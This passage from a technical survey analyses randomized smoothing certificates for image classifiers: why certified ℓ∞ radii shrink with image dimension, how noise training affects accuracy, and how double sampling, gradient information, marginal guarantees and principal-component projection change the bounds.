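With the same noise as before, p1 is 0.75 on the small image and 0.54 on the large one. A single noisy copy of the large image gives almost no information about the label. The majority vote is still right, but the certificate is tiny. The Euclidean radius is half the distance between the two images, or 1.58, whatever σ is, because p1 falls just fast enough to cancel the gain from adding noise. This gives an ℓ∞ radius of 7.3/255 for the small image and 1.0/255 for the large one, although the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.5 in both cases.

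### Distance between the classes

The two examples differ in the Euclidean distance between the classes, which is 2m√d for the grey images and stays at 3.16 for the ten pixels. More generally, certified balls around two images with different labels cannot overlap, so if both images have the same certified radius, that radius is at most half the distance between them. Dividing by √d shows that, for Gaussian smoothing, the certified ℓ∞ radius is at most half the root-mean-square difference per pixel between the two images. To certify 8/255 around both, that difference must be at least 16/255.

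So for the radius to stay constant as d grows, the distance between differently labelled images must grow like √d. The classes can still have the same overall brightness. Two opposite checkerboard patterns work as well as two shades of grey, provided the base classifier compares the noisy copy with the patterns rather than just averaging its pixels.

For two fixed images, this distance is all that matters. When each class contains many images, it is no longer sufficient, because a noisy copy carries only limited information about the original. Pixel values between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, and Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise then gives a limit of

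d · (1/4) / (2σ²) = 1/(8c²)

natural units of information when σ = c√d. The limit is the same in every dimension. At the noise level of the grey example it is about 98 bits. That is far more than the 10 bits needed to name one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But if someone assigned labels at random to 2^200 different images, no classifier could recover them from copies this noisy, however far apart the images were.

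### Photographs at higher resolution

For natural images, whether large noise destroys accuracy depends on why d grows. If a camera records the same scenes with more pixels, each difference between two scenes covers more pixels, so Euclidean distances grow like √d. Photographs then behave like the grey images, as long as their labels are recognisable at low resolution.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with one photograph of a hummingbird at 56 × 56 and 224 × 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise in the large noisy picture but not in the small one. They did not measure accuracy on the same dataset at several resolutions, but their proof does not depend on such measurements. It averages 2 × 2 blocks of pixels and extends to blocks of any size. Averaging b × b blocks divides σ by b. An ℓ∞ attacker gains nothing from the extra pixels, because changing every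 pixel by at most ε changes every block average by at most ε.

For a 224 × 224 image, certifying 8/255 at p1 = 0.99 takes σ = 5.2. The base classifier can turn a noisy copy into any of the following images before it looks for the object:

| Blocks averaged | Resulting image | Noise per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| none | 224 × 224 | 5.2 |
| 4 × 4 | 56 × 56 | 1.3 |
| 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | 0.75 |
| 16 × 16 | 14 × 14 | 0.33 |
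| 32 × 32 | 7 × 7 | 0.16 |

Noise that looks absurd on the full image is therefore equivalent to moderate noise on a thumbnail. The CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues have a standard accuracy of 66% at σ = 0.5 and 47% at σ = 1. If the 7 × 7 block averages of a set of 224 × 224 photographs were exactly the CIFAR-10 images, the same classifiers applied to those averages would reach the same accuracy with noise of σ = 3.5 and σ = 7 on the photographs. A classifier that also used the finer detail might do better. The prediction that the required noise will eventually make classifiers trivial is therefore wrong when only the resolution increases. Accuracy at a given ℓ∞ radius stays at least as high as it was at low resolution, although it may already have been poor there.

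The prediction is more plausible when a larger image shows a wider view. If the label depends on an object that covers the same number of pixels however wide the view is, the distance between classes stays fixed, as in the ten-pixel example.

Block averaging works because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. This is a simple case of the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural images lie close to a surface with far fewer than d dimensions. If the images lie in a known flat space of k dimensions, the classifier can discard the noise outside it, and the remaining noise vector has length about σ√k instead of σ√d. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) mentions a method that uses this idea to reduce the dimension and improve certificates.

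In the preprocessing constants that Cohen and colleagues use for ImageNet, pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so two unrelated photographs differ by roughly 0.3 per pixel. That is about five times the 16/255 needed to certify a radius of 8/255 around both. But the most similar pairs with different labels are much closer. If two photographs differ only in an object that covers 5% of the frame, and by 0.25 per pixel there, their root-mean-square difference is 0.056, or 14/255. Gaussian smoothing cannot certify a radius of 8/255 around both, at any resolution or noise level.

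### How much accuracy networks lose

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls steeply as the noise grows. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) trained networks with the same noise they used for smoothing. They report the accuracy of the worst and best of the ten classes, along with two averages of the certified Euclidean radius. The first average covers only correctly classified images, and the second counts every misclassified image as zero. Dividing the second by the first gives the approximate overall accuracy in the last column.

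| σ | Worst class | Best class | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.34 | 0.28 | 82% |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 64% |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 1.07 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 2.00 | 5% | 53% | 1.40 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 1.80 | 0.32 | 18% |

At σ = 2.4, where the grey images still have p1 = 0.99, CIFAR-10 accuracy is between 18% and 27%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The mean radius over all images peaks between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. Beyond that, the growing number of errors outweighs the larger radii.

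The loss also varies widely between classes. Accuracy on cats falls from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, while accuracy on the best class at σ = 1 is still above two thirds. Average accuracy can therefore hide classes that the smoothed classifier rarely recognises.

### Decision regions that shrink

Mohapatra and colleagues explain the uneven loss by the shape of decision regions, the sets of inputs to which a classifier gives the same label. Suppose the base classifier gives a label only inside a ball of radius R. In high dimension, the noise vector has a length very close to σ√d. Once σ exceeds about R/√d, even a noisy copy of the image at the centre nearly always lands outside the ball, so the smoothed classifier never returns that label. They prove this only for σ above R√(K/d), where K is the number of classes, but their numerical values agree with R/√d. For example, with two classes,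 R = 1 and d = 50, the region vanishes at σ = 0.141.

All images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie within a distance of √d/2 from mid-grey. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a class whose region lies inside the volume of the training data cannot be certified at σ = 0.708 or above in any dimension. Under the more exact calculation, the region already disappears at about σ = 0.5.

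The grey images can still be classified accurately at σ = 16.7 because their decision regions are half-spaces, which extend far beyond the pixel range. The conclusion that large noise must destroy accuracy assumes that a region stays within the volume of the data, but a network's regions need not do so. A network labels every point, including noisy copies with impossible pixel values, and training with noise affects how it labels them. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the assumption is false for networks trained this way. At σ = 1, even the worst class had an accuracy of 21%, so none of the ten regions can have been confined to the ball.

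Unbounded regions can shrink too. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that smoothing pulls back the tip of any region that fits inside a narrow enough circular cone. If the region is itself such a cone, the tip moves back by a distance proportional to σ. With two classes, any cone narrower than a half-space is narrow enough, so the angle between its axis and its side only has to be below 90°. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, that angle must be below 83°.

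For a cone of fixed angle, the retreat per unit of σ grows at least like √d. If σ also grows like √d, the tip retreats at least in proportion to d, while distances between images grow only like √d, so the region contains no images once d is large enough. A circular cone is narrow in every direction perpendicular to its axis. But if a classifier relies on a few averages over many pixels, most directions have no effect on its labels, and its regions do not fit inside such a cone. These theorems therefore describe classes that are narrow in nearly every direction, and the grey images are at the opposite extreme.

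### When training with noise helps

A network trained only on clean images does badly under smoothing for a simpler reason. Cohen and colleagues point out that noisy images in high dimension have almost no overlap with clean ones, so the training data contains nothing like the copies the network must classify. They therefore add noise during training as well. They show that the usual training loss (cross-entropy), computed on noisy copies, approximately bounds how unlikely the network is to label such copies correctly, so reducing the loss pushes up p1 for the right label.

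Much of the accuracy that smoothing appears to destroy is lost only if the network was not trained with noise. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed networks trained with and without noise. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, at least eight of the ten classes had zero accuracy without noise training, whereas the worst class reached 55% with it. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, at least three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy without noise training.

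Accuracy also depends on the amount of training noise. When Cohen and colleagues smoothed with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was highest for a network trained at the same noise level, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. Mohapatra and colleagues showed the network several noisy copies of each image per training step. At σ = 0.5, using 10 or 25 copies raised the accuracy of the worst class from 46% to 51% or 52%, but with 50 copies it fell to zero. They take this as a sign of a more fundamental problem with noise training, but they do not report the spread across runs for this comparison, so a failed training run could also explain the drop.

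They also prove that noise training can go wrong on a toy dataset with three points on a line. One class sits at 0. Most of the other class sits at −a, and the rest, a small share ε of all the data, lies far away on the other side of 0. For large enough noise, the best classifier for the noisy data mislabels nearly all of the second class. The theorem requires the two main points to be extremely close. For ε = 0.01, the gap between them must be less than 1/700 of the data's range. Here too, the classes are too close together for the noise.

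In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) ask which labellings a classifier trained with noise can still represent. In their model, every training image adds weight to its own label at every point, equal to the noise density at that displacement, and the classifier picks the label with the most total weight. If σ is small, each training image outweighs all the others combined at its own position, so the classifier can reproduce any assignment of labels. Above a certain threshold, it can't reproduce every assignment. The proof gives one image a different label from all the rest, which together outweigh it at its own position.

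For Gaussian noise, the threshold is the σ at which, for some training image x, the sum of

exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²/(2σ²))

over all other training images x′ reaches 1. If all N images were at the same distance D from one another, this would happen at about D/√(2 ln N). So the threshold also grows like √d if the distances between images do.

Losing some labellings need not reduce accuracy, because the correct one may still be available, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. An image whose label differs from those of all its neighbours is unusual. For equal numbers of dark and bright grey images, the vote is correct at every noise level.

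Their experiment with random labels shows that noise prevents a network from memorising individual images. They assigned random labels to the MNIST images of handwritten digits, so the network could fit the training set only by memorising. Without noise, it reached 100% training accuracy. With noise, training accuracy fell as σ increased, and smoothing reduced it further, because images close to each other no longer shared a label. With the original labels, images of the same digit tend to lie close together, so blurring the differences between them does less harm.

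Gao and colleagues compared networks trained with and without noise on correctly labelled data from MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs. Accuracy under smoothing collapsed at lower values of σ when networks were trained without noise. Networks trained with noise still lost accuracy steadily as σ increased, though the gap between their training and test accuracy narrowed. Accuracy under attack first rose with σ and then declined. At low noise levels, networks trained with noise resisted attacks about as well without smoothing as with it, but they have no certificate without smoothing.

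## Certificates that use more than the label probabilities

Trained networks lose accuracy as the noise grows, so a defender would prefer to prove a larger radius at the same noise level. The four theorems don't rule this out, because as stated they cover only certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the given label probabilities, including one that just adds up the pixels. A certificate that also uses another measurement of the actual network can exclude such classifiers, so the theorems don't apply to it.

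The single-coordinate classifier from the first section has a true ℓ∞ radius of 76/255 in any dimension, but a certificate that uses only p1 and p2 can prove just 1.4/255 on a CIFAR-sized image, because a pixel-summing classifier has the same two probabilities. An extra measurement removes the factor of √d between these radii only if it distinguishes the two classifiers.

### The distribution of scores

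Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, developed certificates for arbitrary noise distributions. They bound the effect of an attack using f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The certificate covers every distribution of noisy copies whose divergence from the original is no larger than the attack can cause, which includes the distribution under attack. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, explain that this approach can use the full distribution of the classifier's outputs, while the standard certificate uses only the probability of the dominant class.

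For example, suppose the base classifier gives the correct label a score between 0 and 1, and the smoothed classifier returns that label when the average score under Gaussian noise is above 1/2. The score is 0.9 on 80% of the noisy copies and 0.2 on the rest, so the average is 0.76. The average alone certifies a Euclidean radius of only 0.71σ, because the score might be 1 on 76% of the copies and 0 on the others. If we also know that the score is always 0.9 or 0.2, an attack must cut the share of high scores from 80% to 43% to bring the average down to 1/2. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, we can certify that this requires a perturbation of at least 0.82σ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a larger radius of 1.02σ.

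The dimension factor remains because the distribution of scores shows how often each score occurs but not where in the input space. A classifier whose score falls as the pixel sum rises can reproduce any such distribution, and slightly brightening every pixel is still an effective attack on it. In the example, the certified ℓ∞ radius is at most 1.02σ/√d. Knowing the probabilities of all the labels under one noise distribution does not remove the factor either, because the pixel-summing classifier can assign the remaining labels to sums between its two thresholds. The bound of Kumar and colleagues therefore applies unchanged. Ettedgui and colleagues describe the practical gain as slight.

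### The gradient of the smoothed score

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, add the gradient of the top label's probability h(x), which shows how fast this probability changes as the image moves in each direction. For Gaussian noise z, the labels of the noisy copies are enough to compute it:

∇h(x) = E[z · 1{f(x + z) = top label}] / σ².

The indicator 1{…} is 1 for copies with the top label and 0 for the others.

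For a given p1, the gradient is longest when the top label fills a half-space. Its length is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p1))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. At p1 = 0.99, this is 0.0267/σ. Only a half-space reaches this length, so if an exact measurement gives it, the top label must fill a half-space, up to a set of zero volume, and the gradient's direction shows which one. For the single-coordinate classifier, p1 and the gradient are therefore enough to prove the full ℓ∞ radius of 76/255 in any dimension.

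Networks are not half-spaces, so their gradients are shorter and help an attacker less. Suppose p1 is 0.99 and the gradient is zero. For any direction of attack, the worst classifier returns the runner-up label wherever the noise along that direction exceeds 2.58σ in absolute value, so the errors on the two sides of x cancel in the gradient. The certified Euclidean radius is 2.58σ, compared with 2.33σ from p1 alone. At p1 = 0.75 the gain is larger, from 0.67σ to 1.12σ.

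Neither radius depends on d, so the ℓ∞ radius still shrinks as d grows. A classifier that compares the pixel sum with two thresholds has the required p1 and a zero gradient, and it limits the ℓ∞ radius to 2.58σ/√d. Adding two-sided errors of this kind to a half-space gives a similar counterexample for any gradient shorter than the maximum by a fixed factor. Unless the base classifier is almost linear, using the gradient improves only the constant, and the radius still scales as d^(1/p − 1/2).

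The method helps most against attacks in directions away from the gradient, because the certified region extends further there. The certificate depends only on p1, on the gradient's length and on the angle between the gradient and the attack. An ℓ1 attacker can put the whole perturbation into one pixel, and if the gradient is spread over many pixels, such a change is nearly perpendicular to it. Mohapatra and colleagues report large gains for ℓ1 attacks and for ℓ2 attacks confined to one colour channel, smaller gains for unrestricted ℓ2 attacks, and some improvement for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.

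Their optimality result is for certificates that use all the derivatives of the smoothed score at x. The Taylor series of a Gaussian-smoothed score converges everywhere, so these derivatives determine the score at every other input. Such a certificate would find the exact region where the top label's probability exceeds 1/2. They conclude that the impossibility results, and any extensions of them, cannot hold for certificates that use higher-order information.

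That conclusion holds for the complete series but not for a fixed number of derivatives. Suppose all derivatives up to order k are zero at x, and p1 is 0.99. A base classifier can meet these conditions by giving the runner-up label to about 1% of the points near x, in a fine pattern, and to all points far away in the direction (1, …, 1). Small adjustments to the pattern keep the derivatives at zero. The smoothed label changes at a Euclidean distance that depends on k and σ but not on d, so the ℓ∞ radius again shrinks like 1/√d. Higher-order derivatives also quickly become too numerous to handle. For a 224 × 224 image, the matrix of second derivatives has about 11 billion distinct entries.

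### A second noise distribution

Double sampling, the method of Li and colleagues, measures the top label's probability under two noise distributions, p1 under the first and q1 under the second. The smoothed classifier uses only the first, so the second has no effect on its accuracy. The certificate uses the base classifier that has the lowest probability of the top label after the attack, among all those with the measured p1 and q1. By a generalization of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this classifier returns the top label wherever the shifted density is below a weighted sum of the two original densities, with weights found by numerical search.

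In principle, one extra number can make a certificate exact. With two classes, suppose the additional noise covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns the top label. Then q1 is 1, and p1 is the probability of this region under the smoothing noise. These two values determine the base classifier up to a set of zero volume, so the certificate equals the true radius in every ℓp norm. But choosing such noise requires knowing the decision region in advance.

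Their main theorem replaces this knowledge with an assumption called (σ, P)-concentration. Let T be the radius of the ball around x that contains a share P of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The base classifier satisfies the assumption at x if it returns the correct label everywhere in this ball, except on a set of zero volume. In high dimension, T is close to σ√d for any fixed P.

The smoothing noise in the theorem has a density proportional to

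‖z‖₂^(−2k) · exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ′²)), with σ′² = σ²d/(d − 2k).

This choice of σ′ keeps the root-mean-square noise per pixel at σ. Li and colleagues call this noise generalized Gaussian, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues uses that name for a different family. The exponent k lies between d/2 − 15 and d/2, and the additional noise has the same density cut off at length T. Under the concentration assumption, double sampling certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which doesn't shrink with the dimension.

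The proof starts from q1 = 1, which tells the certificate that the base classifier is right throughout the ball. At worst it is wrong everywhere outside. After an attack δ, a noisy copy still gets the correct label if ‖δ + z‖₂ is at most T. In high dimension the noise is nearly perpendicular to δ, so ‖δ + z‖₂² is close to ‖δ‖₂² + ‖z‖₂². For an attack of length cσ√d, the condition becomes approximately

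‖z‖₂² ≤ (1 − c²)σ²d,

and the label is safe if more than half of the noise satisfies it.

Ordinary Gaussian noise fails this test for every fixed c > 0 once d is large, because ‖z‖₂² stays within a fraction of about √(2/d) of σ²d. The length of the theorem's noise varies much more. The ratio ‖z‖₂²/(σ²d) is a gamma variable with shape m = d/2 − k, divided by m, and its spread doesn't shrink as d grows. Because the median of a gamma distribution lies below its mean, ‖z‖₂² ≤ 0.98σ²d with probability above 1/2 for m up to 15, which is enough to allow for c = 0.02 and the approximations.

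At σ = 0.5, the proven ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ is 2.55/255, over three times what Gaussian noise certifies at p1 = 0.99 on a 224 × 224 image. The constant 0.02 is also very conservative, since the same argument gives about 0.29σ√d in high dimension with m = 4, the value used for ImageNet.

Li and colleagues also prove that, with ordinary Gaussian smoothing, no certification method can guarantee a radius of c√d for any c > 0 if the correct label fills exactly the ball. No certificate can exceed the true radius, the distance at which the smoothed label changes, which is about 1.8σ·d^(1/4) for P = 0.99.

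### Whether networks satisfy the assumption

Li and colleagues added random perturbations of different lengths to 100 random ImageNet images and recorded how often a network by Salman and colleagues still gave the correct label. For many images, the label was nearly always correct for perturbations up to the typical length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the assumption may hold for a significant portion of inputs.

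Random perturbations cannot confirm the assumption. At σ = 0.5, the ball around a 224 × 224 image has a radius of about 194. Two unrelated photographs differ by roughly 0.3 per pixel, a distance of about 116, so the ball contains most other photographs. The exact assumption fails for any network that gives even one of them a different label and gives that label to every image sufficiently close to it, because the errors inside the ball then have positive volume. Random noise practically never hits such a small neighbourhood, so the measured curves look perfect even when the assumption is false.

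The assumption also implies more robustness than the theorem guarantees. An ℓ∞ perturbation of slightly less than σ stays inside the ball, so the base classifier would already be robust to almost all such perturbations without smoothing. Two exact probabilities would be enough to prove part of this robustness, which doesn't come from the smoothing.

At a smaller σ, the assumption can hold for tasks with well-separated classes. The uniformly grey images satisfy it whenever σ is below m, half the brightness difference between the classes. In general, two differently labelled images can both satisfy it only if their root-mean-square difference per pixel is at least about 2σ, because the balls around them cannot overlap.

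A standard certificate could also improve with dimension if p1 rose with image size, as the averaging argument suggests it might. Li and colleagues compared 1,000 test images from ImageNet with 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet, which contains smaller versions of ImageNet pictures (d = 12,288). At σ = 0.5, p1 had nearly the same distribution on both datasets, so confidence was not higher on the larger images. However, Tiny ImageNet also has fewer classes (only 200), which confounds the comparison.

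### Measured gains

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues gave each certificate 100,000 samples per image, which double sampling split evenly between its two noise distributions. For networks trained with noise in the usual way, certified accuracy changed as follows.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Equivalent ℓ∞ radius | Standard certificate | Double sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0 | 18/255 | 25.5% | 34.1% |
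| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 41.3% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 9.2/255 | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 47.0% | 48.4% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 13.7% | 18.7% |

The gains are consistent but far too small to change the order of the radius. Both columns use the special smoothing noise, whose length varies widely. With ordinary Gaussian noise and the strongest training methods, the standard certificate achieved accuracy similar to or slightly higher than that of double sampling with its own noise. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the theorem's truncated noise also worked less well than a narrower noise from the same family, because with it the networks were further from satisfying the assumption.

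The benefit of double sampling also depends on how the network was trained. For a network trained with Gaussian noise and then smoothed with the new noise, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radii. Training with the new noise gave higher certified accuracy overall, but double sampling then helped less. Li and colleagues suggest that training methods designed for their certificate could do better.

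Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the squared length in the smoothing noise's exponential with ‖z‖₂^η, again keeping the noise per pixel fixed. If the concentration assumption holds, a smaller η gives a better constant in the √d bound because the noise's length varies more. With d − 2k = 8, moving from η = 2 to η = 1 raises the limiting constant from about 0.29 to 0.43. For real networks, which satisfy the assumption less well, they found that a larger η worked better. The gain in certified accuracy over the original double sampling reached 6.4 percentage points on ImageNet.

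### Many noise distributions

Ettedgui and colleagues extend the idea to any number of additional noise distributions. They compare the result with the perfect certificate, which uses complete knowledge of the base classifier to find the smoothed classifier's true radius, the largest that any certificate can prove. This radius may itself be small. As σ goes to zero, the smoothed classifier approaches the base classifier, which an attacker can easily fool, so even the perfect certificate would give a small radius.

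A single noise distribution can give a loose lower bound on the top label's probability. With noise uniform on a Euclidean ball of radius r and a cone-shaped decision boundary, the gap between this standard bound and the perfect bound widens as the cone narrows. When the cone has no volume, the classifier is effectively constant, so the perfect bound is 1. The standard bound is computed as if every point outside the ball had the wrong label, and for any fixed attack length it tends to 0 as d grows.

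This collapse comes partly from holding r fixed, which reduces the noise in each pixel as d increases. If r grows like σ√d, the gap for an attack of length σ is still substantial, but it tends to 0.38 instead of 1.

Ettedgui and colleagues slightly increased the radius of the noise on CIFAR-10 and checked whether the top label became more likely. If it does, the standard certificate cannot be optimal for that image. The estimated probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. This is weak evidence, because when the two probabilities are nearly equal, sampling error alone would make the second estimate higher about half of the time.

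Their approximation theorem shows that finitely many noise distributions can bring the certificate as close to the perfect one as desired. The proof divides the relevant part of the input space into small cubes and uses noise that is uniform on each cube. The certificate includes only cubes in which every point has the top label. As the cubes shrink, the excluded part near the decision boundary vanishes. However, the number of cubes is exponential in d. Halving each axis already gives 2^3072, or about 10^925, cubes for a CIFAR-10 image.

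Far fewer distributions are enough if one knows the form of the boundary. For example, if the boundary is a cone with its tip at a known point, only its angle is unknown. The share of a ball that the cone fills increases with the angle, so the label probabilities under uniform noise on two concentric balls determine the angle. If the distance to the tip is also unknown, one can enlarge the ball until the label probability first falls below 1, then measure the angle with two larger balls. A network's boundary doesn't have to be a cone, and if its form is unknown, the two measurements leave many other boundaries possible.

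Samples would rarely fall in such a cone anyway. In 3,072 dimensions, a cone whose sides make an angle of 80° with its axis covers fewer than one in 10^21 of the directions from its tip.

Concentric noise is also limited when it is spherically symmetric, as in the cone result and double sampling, because the label probabilities then depend only on what share of each sphere around x has the top label, not on which side the errors lie. The single-coordinate classifier and the pixel-summing classifier have identical probabilities under all such noise, so no number of these noise distributions can raise the single-coordinate classifier's certified ℓ∞ radius above 1.4/255. Double sampling reaches a constant ℓ∞ radius only by proving an ℓ2 radius of order √d, which neither classifier has at fixed σ and p1. Certificates based on the gradient or the grid of cubes do use information about direction.

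### What a finite number of samples can prove

Ettedgui and colleagues say that the obstacles have shifted from an impossibility result to computational challenges. But part of the impossibility result still applies when a certificate has to be computed from samples. It applies to any procedure that obtains the labels of N noisy copies of x, drawn with Gaussian noise of standard deviation at most s. The procedure may combine several noise levels or estimate derivatives, but its guarantee must hold for every base classifier, except with a small probability α over the samples.

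The base classifier can be changed to give the runner-up label to every point beyond a hyperplane at distance t from x, perpendicular to the direction (1, …, 1). A noisy copy of x lands there with probability at most Φ(−t/s), which is one in a million for t = 4.75s. With N = 100,000, the procedure receives the same labels as before in at least 90% of runs. But at the point a distance t from x in that direction, half of the smoothing noise falls beyond the hyperplane, so the top label is no longer guaranteed a majority. A valid procedure can therefore report an ℓ2 radius above 4.75s in only about one run in ten. For ℓ∞ the limit is 4.75s/√d, or 1.6/255 on a 224 × 224 image at s = 0.5.

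The number of samples needed for a constant ℓ∞ radius at fixed s grows exponentially with d. Sampling with wider noise would raise the limit, but only if the base classifier still returned the top label under that noise. The only other way around the argument is to use information about the network beyond its labels on noisy copies of the input, so that the certificate need not cover the altered classifier.

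Double sampling does slightly better because its noise has longer tails in each direction. If all 100,000 samples agree, the cap at the ImageNet settings is about 4.8σ, versus 3.8σ for ordinary Gaussian noise. Reaching the theoretical radius of 0.02σ√d, or 7.8σ on a 224 × 224 image, takes at least 140 million samples, which is nearly two days per image at the speed Cohen and colleagues report. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that sampling error quickly suppresses the √d growth, although double sampling still certified a larger radius than the standard method.

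The gradient also takes many samples to estimate, but for a different reason, which is that the error grows with the dimension d. Estimating all its coordinates from N samples gives a total error of about √(d(1 − p1)/N)/σ. For a 224 × 224 image with p1 = 0.99 and 100,000 samples, the error is at least 4.6 times the length of the gradient. Reducing it to a tenth of the gradient's maximum length would take over 200 million samples. Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledge that the simple estimator needs too many samples to be practical, and they design more efficient estimators for the quantities in their certificate.

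Estimating only the gradient's length takes far fewer samples. One can estimate the gradient separately from each half of the samples and take the inner product of the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so the inner product equals the squared length on average. With 100,000 samples, its error is about 11% of the largest possible squared length. But an ℓ∞ certificate would need the direction in which the classifier is sensitive, which the length doesn't give. Li and colleagues consider the practical improvement from gradient information marginal.

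### Guarantees that hold on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) makes certification less demanding by weakening the guarantee. A standard certificate applies to a particular input, whereas this guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over future inputs. A quick test, called a proxy, determines whether a prediction is approved. On average, for at most a share α of all future inputs, an attack changes the prediction and the proxy still approves it. The attacker may choose any perturbation within the stated radius for each input.

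For example, the proxy could approve a prediction if the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Zargarbashi and colleagues use n unlabelled calibration images from the same distribution as future inputs. They count false approvals on noisy copies of these images and require a rate low enough that no attack can raise it above α. For Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 radius r, the permitted rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), which is 2.7% at α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5.

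With these settings on ImageNet, standard smoothing used 2,000 noisy copies per image and certified 70.1% of the images. The proxy approved 56.1%, using one copy for the certificate and 50 for the majority vote on the label. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy did not approve an image raised the approval rate to 72.4% and used an average of 829 copies per image.

The guarantee doesn't hold separately for each class or each input, so the false approvals could all fall on one kind of image. The 5% is a share of all inputs, including those the proxy doesn't approve, so if the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to 8.9% of the approved ones could have a changed prediction. The bound also averages over possible calibration sets, so the error rate for one particular set can be higher.

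The dimension limit still applies because the permitted rate comes from the usual label-probability bound. An ℓ2 radius of 0.14 on a 224 × 224 image corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.09/255. Larger radii require more calibration images because the procedure adds one false approval to the observed count as a safety margin, so the permitted rate must be at least 1/(n + 1) for n calibration images. With 50,000 calibration images, σ = 0.5 and α = 5%, the ℓ∞ radius cannot exceed 0.81/255, even if the proxy makes no false approvals during calibration.

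## Smoothing in fewer dimensions or with unequal noise

The factor √d in the ℓ∞ certificate includes every coordinate an attacker can change, even those the classifier never uses. If only k coordinates reach the base classifier, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes those coordinates by at most ε√k in Euclidean norm. With Gaussian noise and two classes, the certified ℓ∞ radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p1)/√k. For other p above 2, the divisor is k^(1/2 − 1/p) instead of √k.

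In the earlier task with ten informative pixels, the ordinary certificate gave an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.0/255 on a 224 × 224 image. If we know that the base classifier reads only those ten pixels, we can divide the Euclidean radius of 1.58 by √10 instead of √150,528, which gives the true radius of 0.5 at any image size.

A classifier that reads only k of the d pixels cannot add up all d, but it can still add up those k, so the theorems hold in the smaller space with k in place of d.

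When a reduction mixes pixels instead of selecting them, as most do, the number of remaining dimensions does not determine the penalty. For a linear map A, the penalty depends on the largest Euclidean length of As over all vectors s with entries ±1. Suppose A is an orthogonal projection onto k dimensions. The mean squared length of As over random signs is exactly k, so the largest length is at least √k. It can be as large as √d if the subspace contains (1, …, 1), because the projection then leaves a uniform brightening of the image unchanged.

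### Projecting onto principal components

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, project each image onto the k directions in which the training images vary most, its principal components. They add Gaussian noise to the k resulting numbers, reconstruct an image from them and classify it. If the columns of U are the k directions and R is the usual Euclidean radius in the projected space, the prediction is constant for every perturbation δ with

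‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R.

This region is a cylinder with radius R in the k retained directions and no limit in the others, because the projection removes any change there.

Projecting Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ from d dimensions to k gives Gaussian noise with the same σ. The method is therefore ordinary smoothing of a base classifier that starts with a projection, and p1 and R have their usual meaning. The certificate also covers perturbations of any size in the directions the projection removes, but this does not help against an ℓ∞ attacker who brightens the whole image. The leading principal components of photographs include smooth, nearly uniform patterns, so the projection barely shortens that perturbation, and the ℓ∞ radius stays close to R/√d.

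Other attacks can exploit the discarded low-variance directions. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected network using only these directions. With an ℓ∞ budget about four times as large, this attack succeeded about as often as an unrestricted one. The projection makes such attacks harmless at any size.

They compare certified regions by volume within the cube of possible images. On CIFAR-10 with k = 450, the median volume for correctly classified images is at least 10^−3175, compared with 10^−4377 for ordinary smoothing. This difference of 1,202 orders of magnitude is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so a ball 2.5 times as wide as the ordinary one would have the same volume. Standard accuracy was 85.8% with the projection and 87.8% without it. On SVHN, whose photographs of house numbers are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, k = 150 was enough, and the gain was 2,702 orders of magnitude,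 equivalent to a ball 7.6 times as wide.

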